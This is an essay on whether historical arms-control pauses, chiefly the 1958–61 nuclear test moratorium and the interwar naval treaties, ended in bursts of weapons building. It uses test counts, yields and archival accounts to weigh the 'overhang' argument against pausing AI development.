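# Arms-control pauses that ended in a burst of weapons building, and what they show about pausing AI

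## The claim that a pause stores up capability

A moratorium is an agreed or self-imposed halt to an activity, usually temporary and often without a treaty. Governments have used moratoriums, and treaties with an end date, to limit particular weapons. Two of these limits are famous mainly for how they ended.

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. On September 1, 1961 the Soviet Union began testing again, and within two months it had set off the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did, and both countries tested more in 1962 than in any earlier year.

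In an older case, the leading naval powers signed treaties at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 that capped their fleets, and they mostly stopped starting new battleships. Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the treaties lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain, the United States and Japan all began new battleships in 1937.

Opponents of an AI pause can read both cases as a warning that capability builds up during a pause and appears all at once afterward.

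### The argument applied to AI

The AI version of the claim starts from the difference between a technology and the inputs used to develop it, such as designs, materials, factories, trained people, money or computing power. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes a thought experiment in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chipmakers keep improving their hardware during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train new systems with far more computing power than they had when it began. Capabilities then grow extremely fast, or jump, until they are back on their old trend.

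Faster progress after a pause would be harmful because safety researchers would have less time with each generation of cutting-edge models, and the public would have less time to adjust to each new level of capability. If a pause would end that way, it might be better not to pause and to hope that scarce compute keeps progress smooth. AI Impacts states this argument fairly but doubts it after looking for the same pattern in other technologies.

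The argument holds only if four conditions are all met. The inputs to AI development must keep improving during the pause. Developers must be able to turn those inputs into better systems quickly afterward. The pause must end more or less completely, though in practice new rules might replace it. And the rapid development that follows must do more harm than the delay did good, which is a judgment about AI risk that naval history can't settle.

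In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought examines a proposed deal between the United States and China that would hold back AI software from about 2030 while data centers kept growing. The world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses an estimate from the people who proposed the deal that each tenfold increase in compute makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster after two tenfold increases and roughly 600 times faster after four. If the deal collapsed, a process that would have taken a year might take a couple of weeks in 2033, or a day in 2040. Algorithms that the deal had banned would also be available to any country that broke it. Davidson concludes that such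 a pause could backfire badly, though he is sympathetic to the plan as a whole and would start by freezing the hardware instead.

Some people who don't want AI companies to rush also have this concern. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks humanity has not established the safety or legitimacy needed to create superintelligence. But according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he also warns that a moratorium could let compute accumulate and leave many actors just below the threshold, ready to race when the moratorium ends.

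### A small invented example

To illustrate these terms, suppose a technology improves by 10 points a year. Work stops at the end of year 2, with the score at 20, and resumes three years later. The inputs keep improving during the halt, but more slowly than usual, because nobody is buying them for the halted work or learning from that work. Each year of the halt adds 4 points to the score developers could reach immediately if the halt were lifted.

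| End of year | Score with no halt | Score with a halt in years 3 to 5 | What developers could build at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 32 |
| 6 | 60 | 42 | 42 |
| 7 | 70 | 52 | 52 |
| 8 | 80 | 62 | 62 |

An overhang is the gap between what is being built during a halt and what could be built immediately if the halt ended. Here it reaches 12 points by the end of year 5. In year 6 developers use up the overhang and also make their ordinary 10 points of progress, so the score rises by 22, more than double the old pace. This is a burst, a period after a limit ends when output grows faster than it did before the limit.

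At the end of year 6 the score is still only 42, against 60 without the halt. The 18-point gap never closes, so from then on the score reaches each level 1.8 years later than it would have without the three-year halt. Catch-up means a burst large enough to return the score to where it would have been without the halt. In this example that would take an overhang of 30 points, and the halt would then cause no lasting delay, only a very steep rise in year 6.

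*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which presents a formal model of an AI lab, shows the same pattern. After a pause, the lab crosses each later stretch of capability faster than it would have if it had run at full speed throughout. The pause delays the next milestone by its full length but delays the end of the process by less. The paper also explains that the burst could add risk even if the lab never catches up with its original schedule, provided that danger rises more than in proportion to speed. It notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

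Suppose that, instead of the halt ending for everyone at once, one of two countries that have stopped starts again after two years, when the overhang is 8 points. A breakout is a party's move, open or secret, from compliance to rapid development of whatever was limited. How soon the country benefits depends on its readiness, the ability to resume a halted activity quickly. An overhang can grow without anyone intending it, but readiness is kept up on purpose during the halt, and a government has to decide to fund it. A country that has kept its teams together and maintained its equipment might gain the 8 points within weeks, while one that let its teams scatter might need a year to rehire them.

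When one country starts to break out of an agreement, the complying country has a response window, which is the time it has to act before its rival's gain is decisive. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), growing compute shortens that window even while both sides comply.

### Why the question is live in December 2026

Until recently, most calls to slow AI development came from outside the industry. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal, while a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American organizations of fearmongering.

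Amodei opposes a pause. Pacing, as he uses the term, lets companies keep training models, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons there are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He does not give an overhang as a reason.

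The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, does want a pause. Its researcher Eli Lifland answered Amodei on December 1 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argued that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group had already published Plan A, a detailed scenario for such a deal, in *AI 2040*. In Gan's summary, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040.

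A pause with a restart date, during which compute keeps growing, is close to the situation in the AI Impacts thought experiment. *AI 2040 Plan A* draws a different lesson from arms control. As quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it says that treaties can't last forever and gives the START agreements on nuclear arms as an example. It concludes that an open-ended halt would sooner or later collapse into a chaotic race, and that it is better to go ahead earlier, under good conditions. The plan and its critics therefore both rely on assumptions about what happens when a limit on a dangerous technology ends.

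### Four tests

An accurate account of a pause followed by a burst of weapons building may still provide no evidence about whether the pause stored up capability. Four questions help to identify the cases that do provide evidence.

Whether a pause ended in a burst depends on how the rate of building afterward compares with the rate before the limit began. Output during the pause was close to zero, so any activity afterward would look like a burst by comparison. Even the earlier rate can mislead, since a government that sees a limit coming may hurry to get its work done first. A hurried final year makes the old pace look higher than it normally was and can hide a real burst.

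In the invented example there was no catch-up, so the halt reduced the total even though it ended in a rush. Someone who looked only at year 6 would miss this. With a real halt, nobody can observe what would have been built without it. The usual substitute is to extend the earlier trend, but that is a fairly weak guess for weapons because military budgets change with politics.

A burst of building after a limit ends is evidence of an overhang only if inputs stored during the limit fed it. If a country meets a sudden demand for ships with designs, yards and workers it acquired after the treaty ended, it could have done the same had there never been a treaty, and the rush owes nothing to an overhang. Dates are the best evidence of which inputs were stored, since only designs finished or machines installed before the restart count. AI Impacts applies much the same condition in its own search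 for cases, requiring that better inputs drive the fast growth and that the cause of the pause lie outside the technology.

A war or a new threat, rather than the end of a limit, may have caused the burst of building that followed. A country that expects to be attacked builds more weapons of every kind. If its output of weapons that no treaty had covered rose just as steeply, the end of the treaty explains little. One comment on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a forum copy of the AI Impacts essay, makes this point about navies: the total tonnage of an industrialized country's fleet seems to depend mostly on the international situation, and a rising trend mostly means that the country is spending a larger share of its income on ships.

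The hardest question is whether capability stored up during a pause caused the burst of building after it, because arms limits seldom end at random. They tend to end when some party has decided that it wants the weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and Japan left the naval treaties while it was expanding in China. In each case, the same tension could have caused both the end of the limit and the building that followed, even if the pause had stored up nothing. This problem would not arise if a pause ended on a date fixed years ahead, or when a technical condition was met. The campaign group PauseAI (2024), for example, wants a halt to last until people know how to build powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. A pause that broke down early because one side had lost patience would be much more like the Soviet return to testing in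 1961.

A case supports the overhang argument if stored inputs fed a burst of building and the end of the limit set it off. Whether there was also catch-up matters for a separate question, how much time the halt gained.

### Kinds of evidence, and the cases people remember

It makes sense to start with yearly counts of tests or of ships begun. A long enough series can show whether there was a burst and allow a reasonable estimate of how much of it was catch-up, but it can't show what caused the burst. Government archives are better evidence of causes. A dated order to prepare a test site, or a record of ministers arguing over whether to resume, can establish what a government intended and when, though states open their archives unevenly and the Soviet record is much thinner than the American one. Industrial records, such as design files, shipyard capacity and appropriations, are the most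 direct evidence of whether the pause stored up capability.

All of this concerns one particular case. To learn whether it was typical, researchers have to look at other limits that ended, or search many technologies for a halt followed by a rush. They can also use formal models to work out what follows if compute grows at a given rate while capability stands still, but they have to assume the growth rate. The most relevant evidence comes from AI itself, on how much of its progress comes from compute and how far compute would keep growing under a pause. That evidence cannot include the end of a long worldwide pause, since none has taken place.

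Case histories can mislead because people remember the cases that ended badly. Suppose, for illustration, that thirty arms limits have ended and three of them ended in a rush to build weapons. A writer who looks for precedents and thinks only of those three will conclude that limits end in a rush, when only one in ten did. Better archives and closer study of those three cases would not reveal the mistake, because it comes from leaving out the other twenty-seven.

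Pauses that ended in a burst of weapons building are easier to remember than those that didn't. The Soviet tests of 1961 were frightening and made headlines around the world. Historians have little to write about when a limit expires and nobody hurries to build. Limits that governments renewed or turned into permanent bans are missing from lists of how limits end because they didn't end, even though lasting is one possible outcome of a pause.

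The remedy is to choose cases by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as every limit of a certain kind within a certain period. AI Impacts did something similar when it went through several hundred graphs of technological progress instead of starting from famous examples. The drawback is that most of the technologies in such collections never had rival governments racing to build them in secret. The two famous cases did, so they are worth studying closely to learn how a rush happens and what goes into it. But they are a very poor sample for estimating how often a halt ends in a rush.

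## Nuclear test counts before and after the 1958–61 moratorium

The test record is the easiest part of the nuclear case to check. Both governments eventually published dated lists of their tests, so readers can count how many each country conducted before and after the halt.

The Soviet figures below come from the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, an American reprint of the official Russian list of 1996. Norris and Cochran's *United States Nuclear Tests* (1994) gives both counts and yields for the United States. Yield is an explosion's energy, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million.

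| Year | Soviet tests | Soviet yield (megatons) | US tests | US yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 0.2 |
| 1956 | 9 | 2.0 | 18 | 20.8 |
| 1957 | 16 | 6.2 | 32 | 0.3 |
| 1958 | 34 | 16.2 | 77 | 35.6 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59 | 86.4 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1962 | 79 | 133.8 | 98 | 24.1 |
| 1963 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 0.6 |
| 1964 | 9 | 0.1 | 47 | 1.1 |

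The counts are firm, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) gives the same American total for each of these years once joint tests with Britain are included. The American yields are partly estimates because the government announced only a range for many tests. For those, Norris and Cochran used a typical value, such as 6 kilotons for an early test announced as under 20.

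### Why other lists give other numbers

Other sources give slightly different figures. One common tally lists 36 Soviet tests in 1958, 57 in 1961 and 78 in 1962, and separately counts five very high-altitude tests, known as Project K, two in 1961 and three in 1962. With those five included, the tally matches the official Russian list for 1961 and exceeds it by two tests in 1958 and two in 1962. The extra tests appear to be fizzles, bombs that failed to explode properly, which that list leaves out although it includes some other failures.

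A bigger source of confusion is the difference between a test and a device. Both countries count several underground explosions as one test, called a salvo, if they happen within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle two kilometers across. By this rule, the Soviet Union held 715 tests during the Cold War but set off 969 devices. Counting devices instead of tests raises the Soviet total by about a third, but it doesn't change the Soviet figures for the years in the table, because the Soviet Union fired no salvos until 1965.

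The official Soviet count also excludes about 100 experiments that the Nuclear Weapon Archive calls hydronuclear tests. These used real bomb material but were designed to release less energy than a ton of TNT.

Most of the small discrepancies in American counts come from how sources classify British tests. The Arms Control Association lists 47 American tests for 1963, while the Energy Department now lists 43, plus four held jointly with Britain. The association uses the 1994 edition of the department's list, as it explains in *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Lists from before December 1993 can be less accurate, because until then the United States kept 204 of its tests secret. Seventeen of these were in 1964 and four in 1963, but none were in 1962 or earlier, so the secrecy does not affect the comparison across the moratorium.

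### How fast testing resumed

Soviet testing surged after the moratorium. Between September 1 and November 4, 1961, the Soviet Union held 59 tests, nearly one a day. It held one underground test in February 1962, then resumed on August 1 and held another 78 by the end of December. Over those sixteen months it averaged 8.6 tests a month, about three times its rate in 1958 and more than six times its rate in 1957.

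Comparing one test series with another makes the change look smaller. In the last weeks before the moratorium, from September 30 to November 3, 1958, the Soviet Union held 21 tests in 35 days. In the autumn of 1961 it held 59 in 65 days. The daily pace was about 50% faster than in 1958, and the series lasted nearly twice as long. Soviet crews had already come fairly close to the 1961 pace before a halt could create any backlog.

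The American burst came more slowly. The United States resumed testing on September 15, 1961, but only underground, and Kennedy held back atmospheric tests until the spring of 1962 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The country conducted ten tests by the end of 1961 and 98 in 1962, its highest total for any year. From the resumption to the end of 1962 it averaged about 7 tests a month, a large increase over the 1957 rate of 2.7 but only a slight one over the 1958 rate of 6.4.

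### Whether either country caught up

Estimating catch-up requires a guess at how many tests each country would have run from 1959 to 1962 without a moratorium. Three simple guesses are that testing would have stayed at its 1957 level, stayed at its 1958 level, or kept growing as it had since 1955. For the growth case, the table below raises the count each year by the average yearly increase from 1955 to 1958, which was about 9 tests for the Soviet Union and 20 for the United States.

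| Baseline for 1959–62 | Soviet tests expected | Soviet actual (138) as a share | US tests expected | US actual (108) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 rate held flat | 64 | 216% | 128 | 84% |
| 1958 rate held flat | 136 | 101% | 308 | 35% |
| Growth of 1955–58 continued | 229 | 60% | 505 | 21% |

Depending on the row, the Soviet Union did much more than catch up, just caught up, or fell well short. The middle result is best treated as a draw, because it depends on a handful of failed bombs. On the official list, the Soviet Union passed the 1958 baseline by two tests. On the tally that has 36 tests in 1958, it needed 144 tests and held 140.

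The burst of Soviet testing was also brief. After December 1962 the Soviet Union did not test again until March 1964, a gap that the Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes to the test-ban negotiations and to preparations for large-scale underground testing. From the start of 1959 to the end of 1964, the Soviet Union held 147 tests. It would have held 204 in those six years at its 1958 rate, or 96 at its 1957 rate.

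The growth baseline is the least reliable. A straight line is only one way to extend the trend. Soviet testing had grown by an average of 78 percent a year since 1955, and at that rate the country would have held about 700 tests from 1959 to 1962. It never held more than 79 in any year. Four data points are too few to support that kind of forecast, and even the straight line assumes that the 1958 jump was part of a lasting trend.

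The timing of Soviet nuclear tests in 1958 makes it likely that the Soviet Union rushed to test before each halt that year. It held 11 tests in the four weeks before it announced a halt at the end of March. It then tested nothing until September 30, when it began a series of 21 tests that ran up to the moratorium. The last two, on November 1 and 3, took place after the Geneva talks had opened. These two periods totaled nine weeks and included 32 of the year's 34 tests. Soviet tests usually came in series, so the bunching alone does not prove there was a rush.

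The Americans also hurried to finish their tests. Burr and Montford report last-minute tests by all three nuclear powers in September and October. On September 30 the physicist Edward Teller, who ran the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, told the State Department that several small "tactical" and "defensive" devices were still to be tested before the moratorium began.

But some of the American tests of 1958 would have happened anyway. Hardtack, the main American series that year, was already planned in March, five months before Eisenhower offered to stop testing. A working group under the physicist Hans Bethe advised against any halt before the series was over, in a report since published by the U.S. State Department. Using 1958 as the baseline probably sets it too high, while using 1957 may set it too low because both countries' programs were still growing. With a baseline somewhere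 between those two years' rates, the Soviet Union had, by the end of 1962, made up all the tests it missed.

The United States fell short of all three baselines, but its 1957 figure may be somewhat high for a normal year. It averaged just under 23 tests a year from 1955 to 1957, or 91 over four years, and the actual total of 108 was higher.

If the coming moratorium caused the United States to move tests forward into 1958, those tests should be counted along with the ones that followed it. Counted this way, the United States held 185 tests from 1958 to 1962, more than the 160 it would have held in five years at the 1957 rate. Its total never came near what the 1958 rate would have produced, even though it kept testing through 1963 and 1964 while the Soviet Union mostly did not.

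### The same sums by yield

A count gives every explosion the same weight. Adding up yields instead changes the result for both countries, in opposite directions.

| Baseline for 1959–62 | Soviet megatons expected | Soviet actual (220.3) | Soviet actual without the five largest shots (93.0) | US megatons expected | US actual (24.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 rate held flat | 24.9 | 8.8 times | 3.7 times | 1.4 | 17 times |
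| 1958 rate held flat | 64.9 | 3.4 times | 1.4 times | 142.5 | 0.17 times |
| Growth of 1955–58 continued | 112.8 | 2.0 times | 0.8 times | 260.6 | 0.09 times |

Measured by yield, the Soviet Union caught up in every row of the table and far exceeded the total it would otherwise have reached. The Natural Resources Defense Council gives a combined yield of 127.3 megatons for the five largest Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962, which is 58 percent of the total for both years. One of them, on October 30, 1961, yielded 50 megatons, about three times as much as all the Soviet tests of 1958 combined. The largest Soviet explosion before the moratorium had been 2.9 megatons.

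Without those five shots, the yield of the other 133 tests is still well above the 1958 rate, though below the growth line. The Soviet burst in yield was therefore real, but it was so large because the Soviet Union chose to explode a few enormous bombs.

A single year can be a misleading baseline for American testing. The United States tested its big bombs in the Pacific in 1956 and 1958, and in 1957 it tested almost nothing but small ones in Nevada. Projecting 1957's yield forward therefore makes 1962 look like a huge burst. A more sensible comparison is between the four years before the halt and the four years starting in 1959, when the American yield fell from 57 megatons to 24.

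Errors in the estimates could not reverse this. Another estimate of the total yield of all American tests is about 17 megatons higher than Norris and Cochran's, but even if the whole difference came from 1962, the later total would be only 41 megatons.

American weapons could have kept improving even as total yield fell. In early 1958, Bethe's group thought the country's smaller and lighter weapons had the most room to improve, and progress on those adds very little to total yield.

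### What the Soviet tests gained

Whether the Soviet Union made up the progress it lost during the moratorium depends on what it learned from its later tests, not just on how many it conducted. American scientists had some idea of what it learned. Aircraft collected fallout from the Soviet explosions, and instruments recorded their shock, heat, sound and light. A panel of weapons scientists under Bethe used this evidence to work out what kinds of bomb the Soviets had tested.

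The Americans believed they were ahead when the moratorium began. In March 1958, Bethe's earlier group expected the United States to be ahead "in nearly all weight classes" of weapons by the end of that year. In November, according to Burr and Montford, Bethe told the acting secretary of state that the United States had weapons of "every type in every yield" and understood the inner workings of a nuclear explosion better than the Soviets did.

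The tests of autumn 1961 shook that confidence. The panel, officially the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962), met in November, December and January and called what it saw "highly sophisticated". Its main measure was weight for yield, the explosive power a designer can get from a bomb of a given weight, which matters because a missile can lift only so much. For weapons down to about 1,000 pounds, the Soviet devices matched the best that American designers could expect to build from what they had learned in 1958. The panel could not explain a couple of the devices with any technology it knew.

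One scientist at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviets had caught up with the United States in weapon design. He worried less about the Soviets getting more yield for a given weight than about what they were learning from explosions at different altitudes. These effects tests show how a nuclear blast affects missiles, radar and communications, and he thought them extremely important for military planning.

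Time's *The Atom The Grimmest Meeting* gave the public an alarming account of a government estimate centered on the Bethe report. It reported that the Soviets had made "giant strides" in thermonuclear weapons, which get much of their energy from fusion, and were rapidly catching up in smaller battlefield weapons. The magazine warned that the United States might lose its mastery of the weapon it had invented unless it moved fast.

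Bethe (1962), in *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group Meeting, October 4*, reexamined the simpler fission weapons in the 1961 Soviet series, using debris the Americans had collected from 16 tests. Some of these devices were boosted, meaning that a little fusion fuel in the core raised the yield. Most of the unboosted ones strongly resembled devices the Soviets had tested in 1957 and 1958, and a good part of the group repeated or slightly altered old designs. In the 1962 series, only two of the ten or so fission devices with usable debris were boosted, so Soviet designers seem to have put less effort into boosting than they had a year earlier.

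By 1963 official opinion was much calmer. The NSAM 205 Committee (1963), which reviewed the panel's findings, concluded in February that the Soviets had somewhat extended their abilities below a megaton, but that the advances were "not of major significance" for their military strength. In August the committee concluded that two years of Soviet fission testing had produced better warheads for battlefield and defensive use, but it again found no significant change in Soviet military capability. Officials who compared the two arsenals during the test-ban debate rated them about equal between 2 and 10 megatons and put the United States clearly ahead below 2. They also thought the Soviets probably had no intercontinental missile able to carry their largest bomb.

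These judgments came from people with something at stake. Apart from Bethe, every member of the panel that met in the winter of 1961–62 worked at Livermore or Los Alamos, and Burr and Montford list the weapons laboratories among those pressing Kennedy to test. In August 1963 the administration had the opposite incentive, because it had just signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all but underground tests, and needed the Senate to approve it. But the committee had reached much the same conclusion in February, before there was a treaty to defend, which makes its view somewhat more credible than the first alarm.

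Few people could make the comparison at the time. When Colonel Karl Gould forwarded the panel's February report, he asked for access to stay on a "strict need-to-know basis" (Gould, 1963, *Memorandum from Gould to the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense*).

The Russian list, published more than thirty years later, gives some of the details that American officials had to guess. Of the 59 tests it lists for 1961, 47 were for developing or improving weapons, six for studying weapons effects, four for safety and two for basic physics. The Natural Resources Defense Council thinks that five tests in 1961 and 1962 probably served missile defense. Four of them exploded in space, and the three largest, at 300 kilotons each, took place around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. These tests fit the Los Alamos scientist's worry about altitude fairly well. The 50-megaton bomb, which added more to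 the Soviet total in megatons than any other test, never entered service.

### What the counts leave open

On October 30, 1961, the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb and, in Kazakhstan, a 90-ton device. Each counts as one test, though the larger explosion was more than 500,000 times as powerful. At least 14 of the 59 Soviet tests that year released less than a kiloton, and one of the safety tests released less than a ton. Designers can still learn from small explosions, and a safety test may succeed because it releases almost no nuclear energy. Neither the number of tests nor their total yield therefore measures how much weapon designers learned in a given year.

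The counts also don't show why testing surged. Khrushchev faced the Berlin crisis and pressure from his own military to end the moratorium, according to Burr and Montford. The United States resumed testing after the Soviets did, so the 98 tests of 1962 may have been as much a response to Soviet testing as a release of tests held back during the moratorium.

Norris and Cochran attribute the large American total in 1962, and another 29 tests in the first half of 1963, to the expectation of a ban on atmospheric tests. If they are right, 1962 was partly a rush to test before a limit, as 1958 had been, and there would have been many tests that year even if the moratorium had left no backlog. Their explanation fits 1963 better than the spring of 1962, when the Geneva talks had just failed. Khrushchev kept rejecting a ban limited to atmospheric, underwater and space tests until late spring 1963.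 Still, the United States had been proposing such a ban on and off since 1959, so a laboratory director who thought one might come had good reason to test while he could.

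## What the two sides did during the test moratorium

A count of explosions doesn't show whether the bombs tested in 1961 were developed before the moratorium, during it, or in a rush at the end. To learn that, historians depend on American files, official histories, and the memoirs that Soviet weapon designers began to publish when the Cold War ended.

The most detailed American history is *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985). William Ogle was a Los Alamos physicist who worked on nuclear tests from the first explosion in 1945 until he died in 1984. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons work, ordered the history as background for anyone who might have to restart testing quickly. It draws on interviews with at least 72 people. Ogle had been one of the planners, and he is often scathing about the officials who let the test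 organization shrink.

### A halt without a treaty

The moratorium rested on separate announcements rather than a signed agreement. On August 22, 1958, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from October 31, the day talks were to open, and to extend the halt year by year if the talks went well. A week later Khrushchev accepted the date for the talks. John S. Foster Jr., a former director of Livermore, points out in the foreword to Ogle's book that Khrushchev did not accept a moratorium.

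The United States kept to its deadline even though one device was still waiting to be tested. On the night of October 30, the device hung from a balloon in Nevada while its crew waited for weather that would not carry the blast toward Las Vegas. After midnight, General Alfred Starbird, who ran weapons work at the Commission, called off the test because the talks would open in a few hours. The Soviet Union tested on November 1 and 3. Starbird recommended that the United States resume at once if the Soviets tested again, but they didn't.

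No foreign inspectors watched either country's test sites. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides had concluded at Geneva that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions of one kiloton or more and 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. Neither side built the posts, because the diplomats could not agree on who would staff them or who could order an inspection.

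The technical agreement soon came into doubt as well. Readings from the last Nevada tests suggested to American officials that the posts would miss many underground explosions smaller than about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off inside a very large cavity, which would reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 300. According to Burr and Montford, the new American data made it seem harder than it was to tell explosions from earthquakes, but that only became clear later.

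In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the halt to the end of the year, then let the commitment lapse. On December 29 he said the United States was free to resume testing but would announce any decision to do so in advance. Khrushchev answered that the Soviet Union would not test unless Western countries did, a pledge the Nuclear Weapon Archive dates to January 3, 1960. For the next twenty months the halt depended on that conditional promise and on American restraint. France, which had made no such promise, set off its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and two more by the end of the year.

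Without inspection, officials had to guess what the other side was doing. By the end of 1960, Ogle writes, the Commission and its scientific advisers seem to have convinced themselves that the Soviets were probably testing in secret. The official Russian list shows no tests in 1959 or 1960. The bigger danger was that the Soviet Union would prepare for future tests, because it had promised only to stop testing.

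### How the Soviets built the 50-megaton bomb

In *An unearthly spectacle*, Wellerstein (2021) used Russian memoirs and official histories to trace the 50-megaton bomb in the 1961 series back to 1956. That year Soviet engineers built RDS-202, a hydrogen bomb with an intended yield of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons. Its casing was eight meters long and two meters across, and workers welded the front section from 1,520 pieces. The bomb was ready by the fall, but officials put off the test because nobody could predict the blast and fallout well enough. The government put the bomb into storage in 1957 and decided in 1958 to dismantle it, keeping only the casing.

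Meanwhile, two young physicists, Yuri Trutnev and Yuri Babaev, had found a better design for a hydrogen bomb. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb explodes first, and its energy compresses and ignites a second stage. Trutnev and Babaev improved the transfer of energy between the stages, so a bomb of a given size could release much more energy. The Soviets tested the new design successfully in February 1958, eight months before the moratorium.

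Work on a superbomb seems to have begun during the halt in response to foreign press speculation in May 1960 about bombs of a thousand megatons or more. Victor Adamski, one of the designers, later recalled that Andrei Sakharov and others checked whether such reports were plausible and came up with the scheme they eventually used. They apparently planned a smaller experiment before they came across the old casing.

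On June 21, 1961, Khrushchev told a rally in Moscow that the Soviet Union would resume testing as soon as the United States did. On July 10, he called the weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would resume that fall. Sakharov was the only one who objected openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. Khrushchev was furious and told him, "don't try to tell us what to do or how to behave." Sakharov obeyed and went on to manage the superbomb project.

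The team designed and built the bomb in less than four months.

| Part of the project | When it was done |
|---|---|
| Casing | 1956, for a bomb the Soviets never tested |
| More efficient two-stage design | Tested in February 1958 |
| First rough scheme for a giant bomb | After the press reports of May 1960 |
| Khrushchev's approval | Summer of 1961 |
| Detailed design and manufacture | July to October 1961 |
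| Last design changes | A few days before the test on October 30, 1961 |

Sakharov's colleague Evsei Rabinowich decided that the bomb would not work. Sakharov disagreed but lacked the mathematical tools to prove it, so he made late changes to the design to reduce the risk of failure. He also replaced uranium in the final stage with lead, which cut the yield from 100 megatons to 50 and greatly reduced the fallout.

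Soviet designers disagreed about how new the bomb was. Leonid Feoktistov, of the rival laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, later looked at the warhead and saw little more than "an increase in weight and size." Three of its builders replied that the bomb relied on familiar principles but could easily have failed. American officials expected a comparable job to take longer. In October 1961 the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Kennedy that a 100-megaton weapon could enter the American stockpile in six months to a year if it had the highest priority. But he meant a weapon ready for military use, which takes more work than a single test device.

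The two most valuable inputs to the Soviet bomb, the casing and the better two-stage design, existed before the moratorium began. Soviet designers kept them through the halt and added a rough scheme in 1960. The moratorium also can't explain why the Soviet Union had no superbomb in 1957, because worries about blast and fallout had stopped the earlier one. The largest explosion of the 1961 series is therefore only weak evidence that the halt itself caused capability to build up.

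### The rest of the 1961 series

It is harder to say how much of the rest of the series came from work done during the moratorium. The official Russian list gives a date and purpose for each of the 59 tests of 1961, but not when designers began work on each device.

The dates give a rough idea of how much of the work began after the Kremlin meeting on July 10. The first test took place 53 days after the meeting, and the series ended 64 days later. The superbomb took 112 days from the meeting to the explosion, even with a casing already in storage and the country's leader following its progress. Few of the other bombs, then, can have been completely new designs begun after the meeting. But designers could have modified an existing bomb more quickly, so some of the series may still have been new work.

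Bethe found that many of the 1961 fission devices resembled earlier ones, which also points to older work. The devices that surprised his panel suggest that Soviet designers had made progress while testing was suspended. *Russia's 57-Megaton Tsar Bomb*, a popular account in The National Interest, also describes them as developing and refining weapons during the halt. The 1961 tests most likely combined a large stock of designs from before July 1961, some of them older than the moratorium, with a few projects that scientists rushed through that summer.

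The date when preparations began at the test sites is just as uncertain. When Kennedy announced the first American test, he said the Soviets had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). He presumably inferred the preparation from the Soviet test series itself. A country can't easily hold nearly one nuclear test a day without crews, aircraft and instruments already in place, and the seven weeks after the July meeting were a short time to assemble them. Either the Soviet Union began preparing before that meeting, or its test organization had stayed nearly ready throughout the moratorium.

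The world got much less notice than the scientists did. Moscow announced on August 30 that it was abandoning the moratorium, and it tested on September 1.

### American laboratories without tests

The two American weapons laboratories responded differently to the halt. At Livermore, Edward Teller wanted to keep testing underground, in deep space, or under any arrangement diplomats might allow. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought a test ban might benefit the United States and perhaps the world. He also saw no need for a very fast restart. "What do a few months matter?" he asked, arguing that a design took four years to go from a test to the stockpile.

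Designers had plenty to do at first, because the tests of 1958 had produced more data than the computers of the time could fully use. In March 1961 one laboratory told the Commission that it was still combining the results of all earlier tests into a common set of data and calculating methods.

In January 1961, Harold Brown, who succeeded Teller at Livermore, wrote that more elaborate calculations and some experiments had partly replaced tests, and that weapons design had still progressed, but considerably more slowly.

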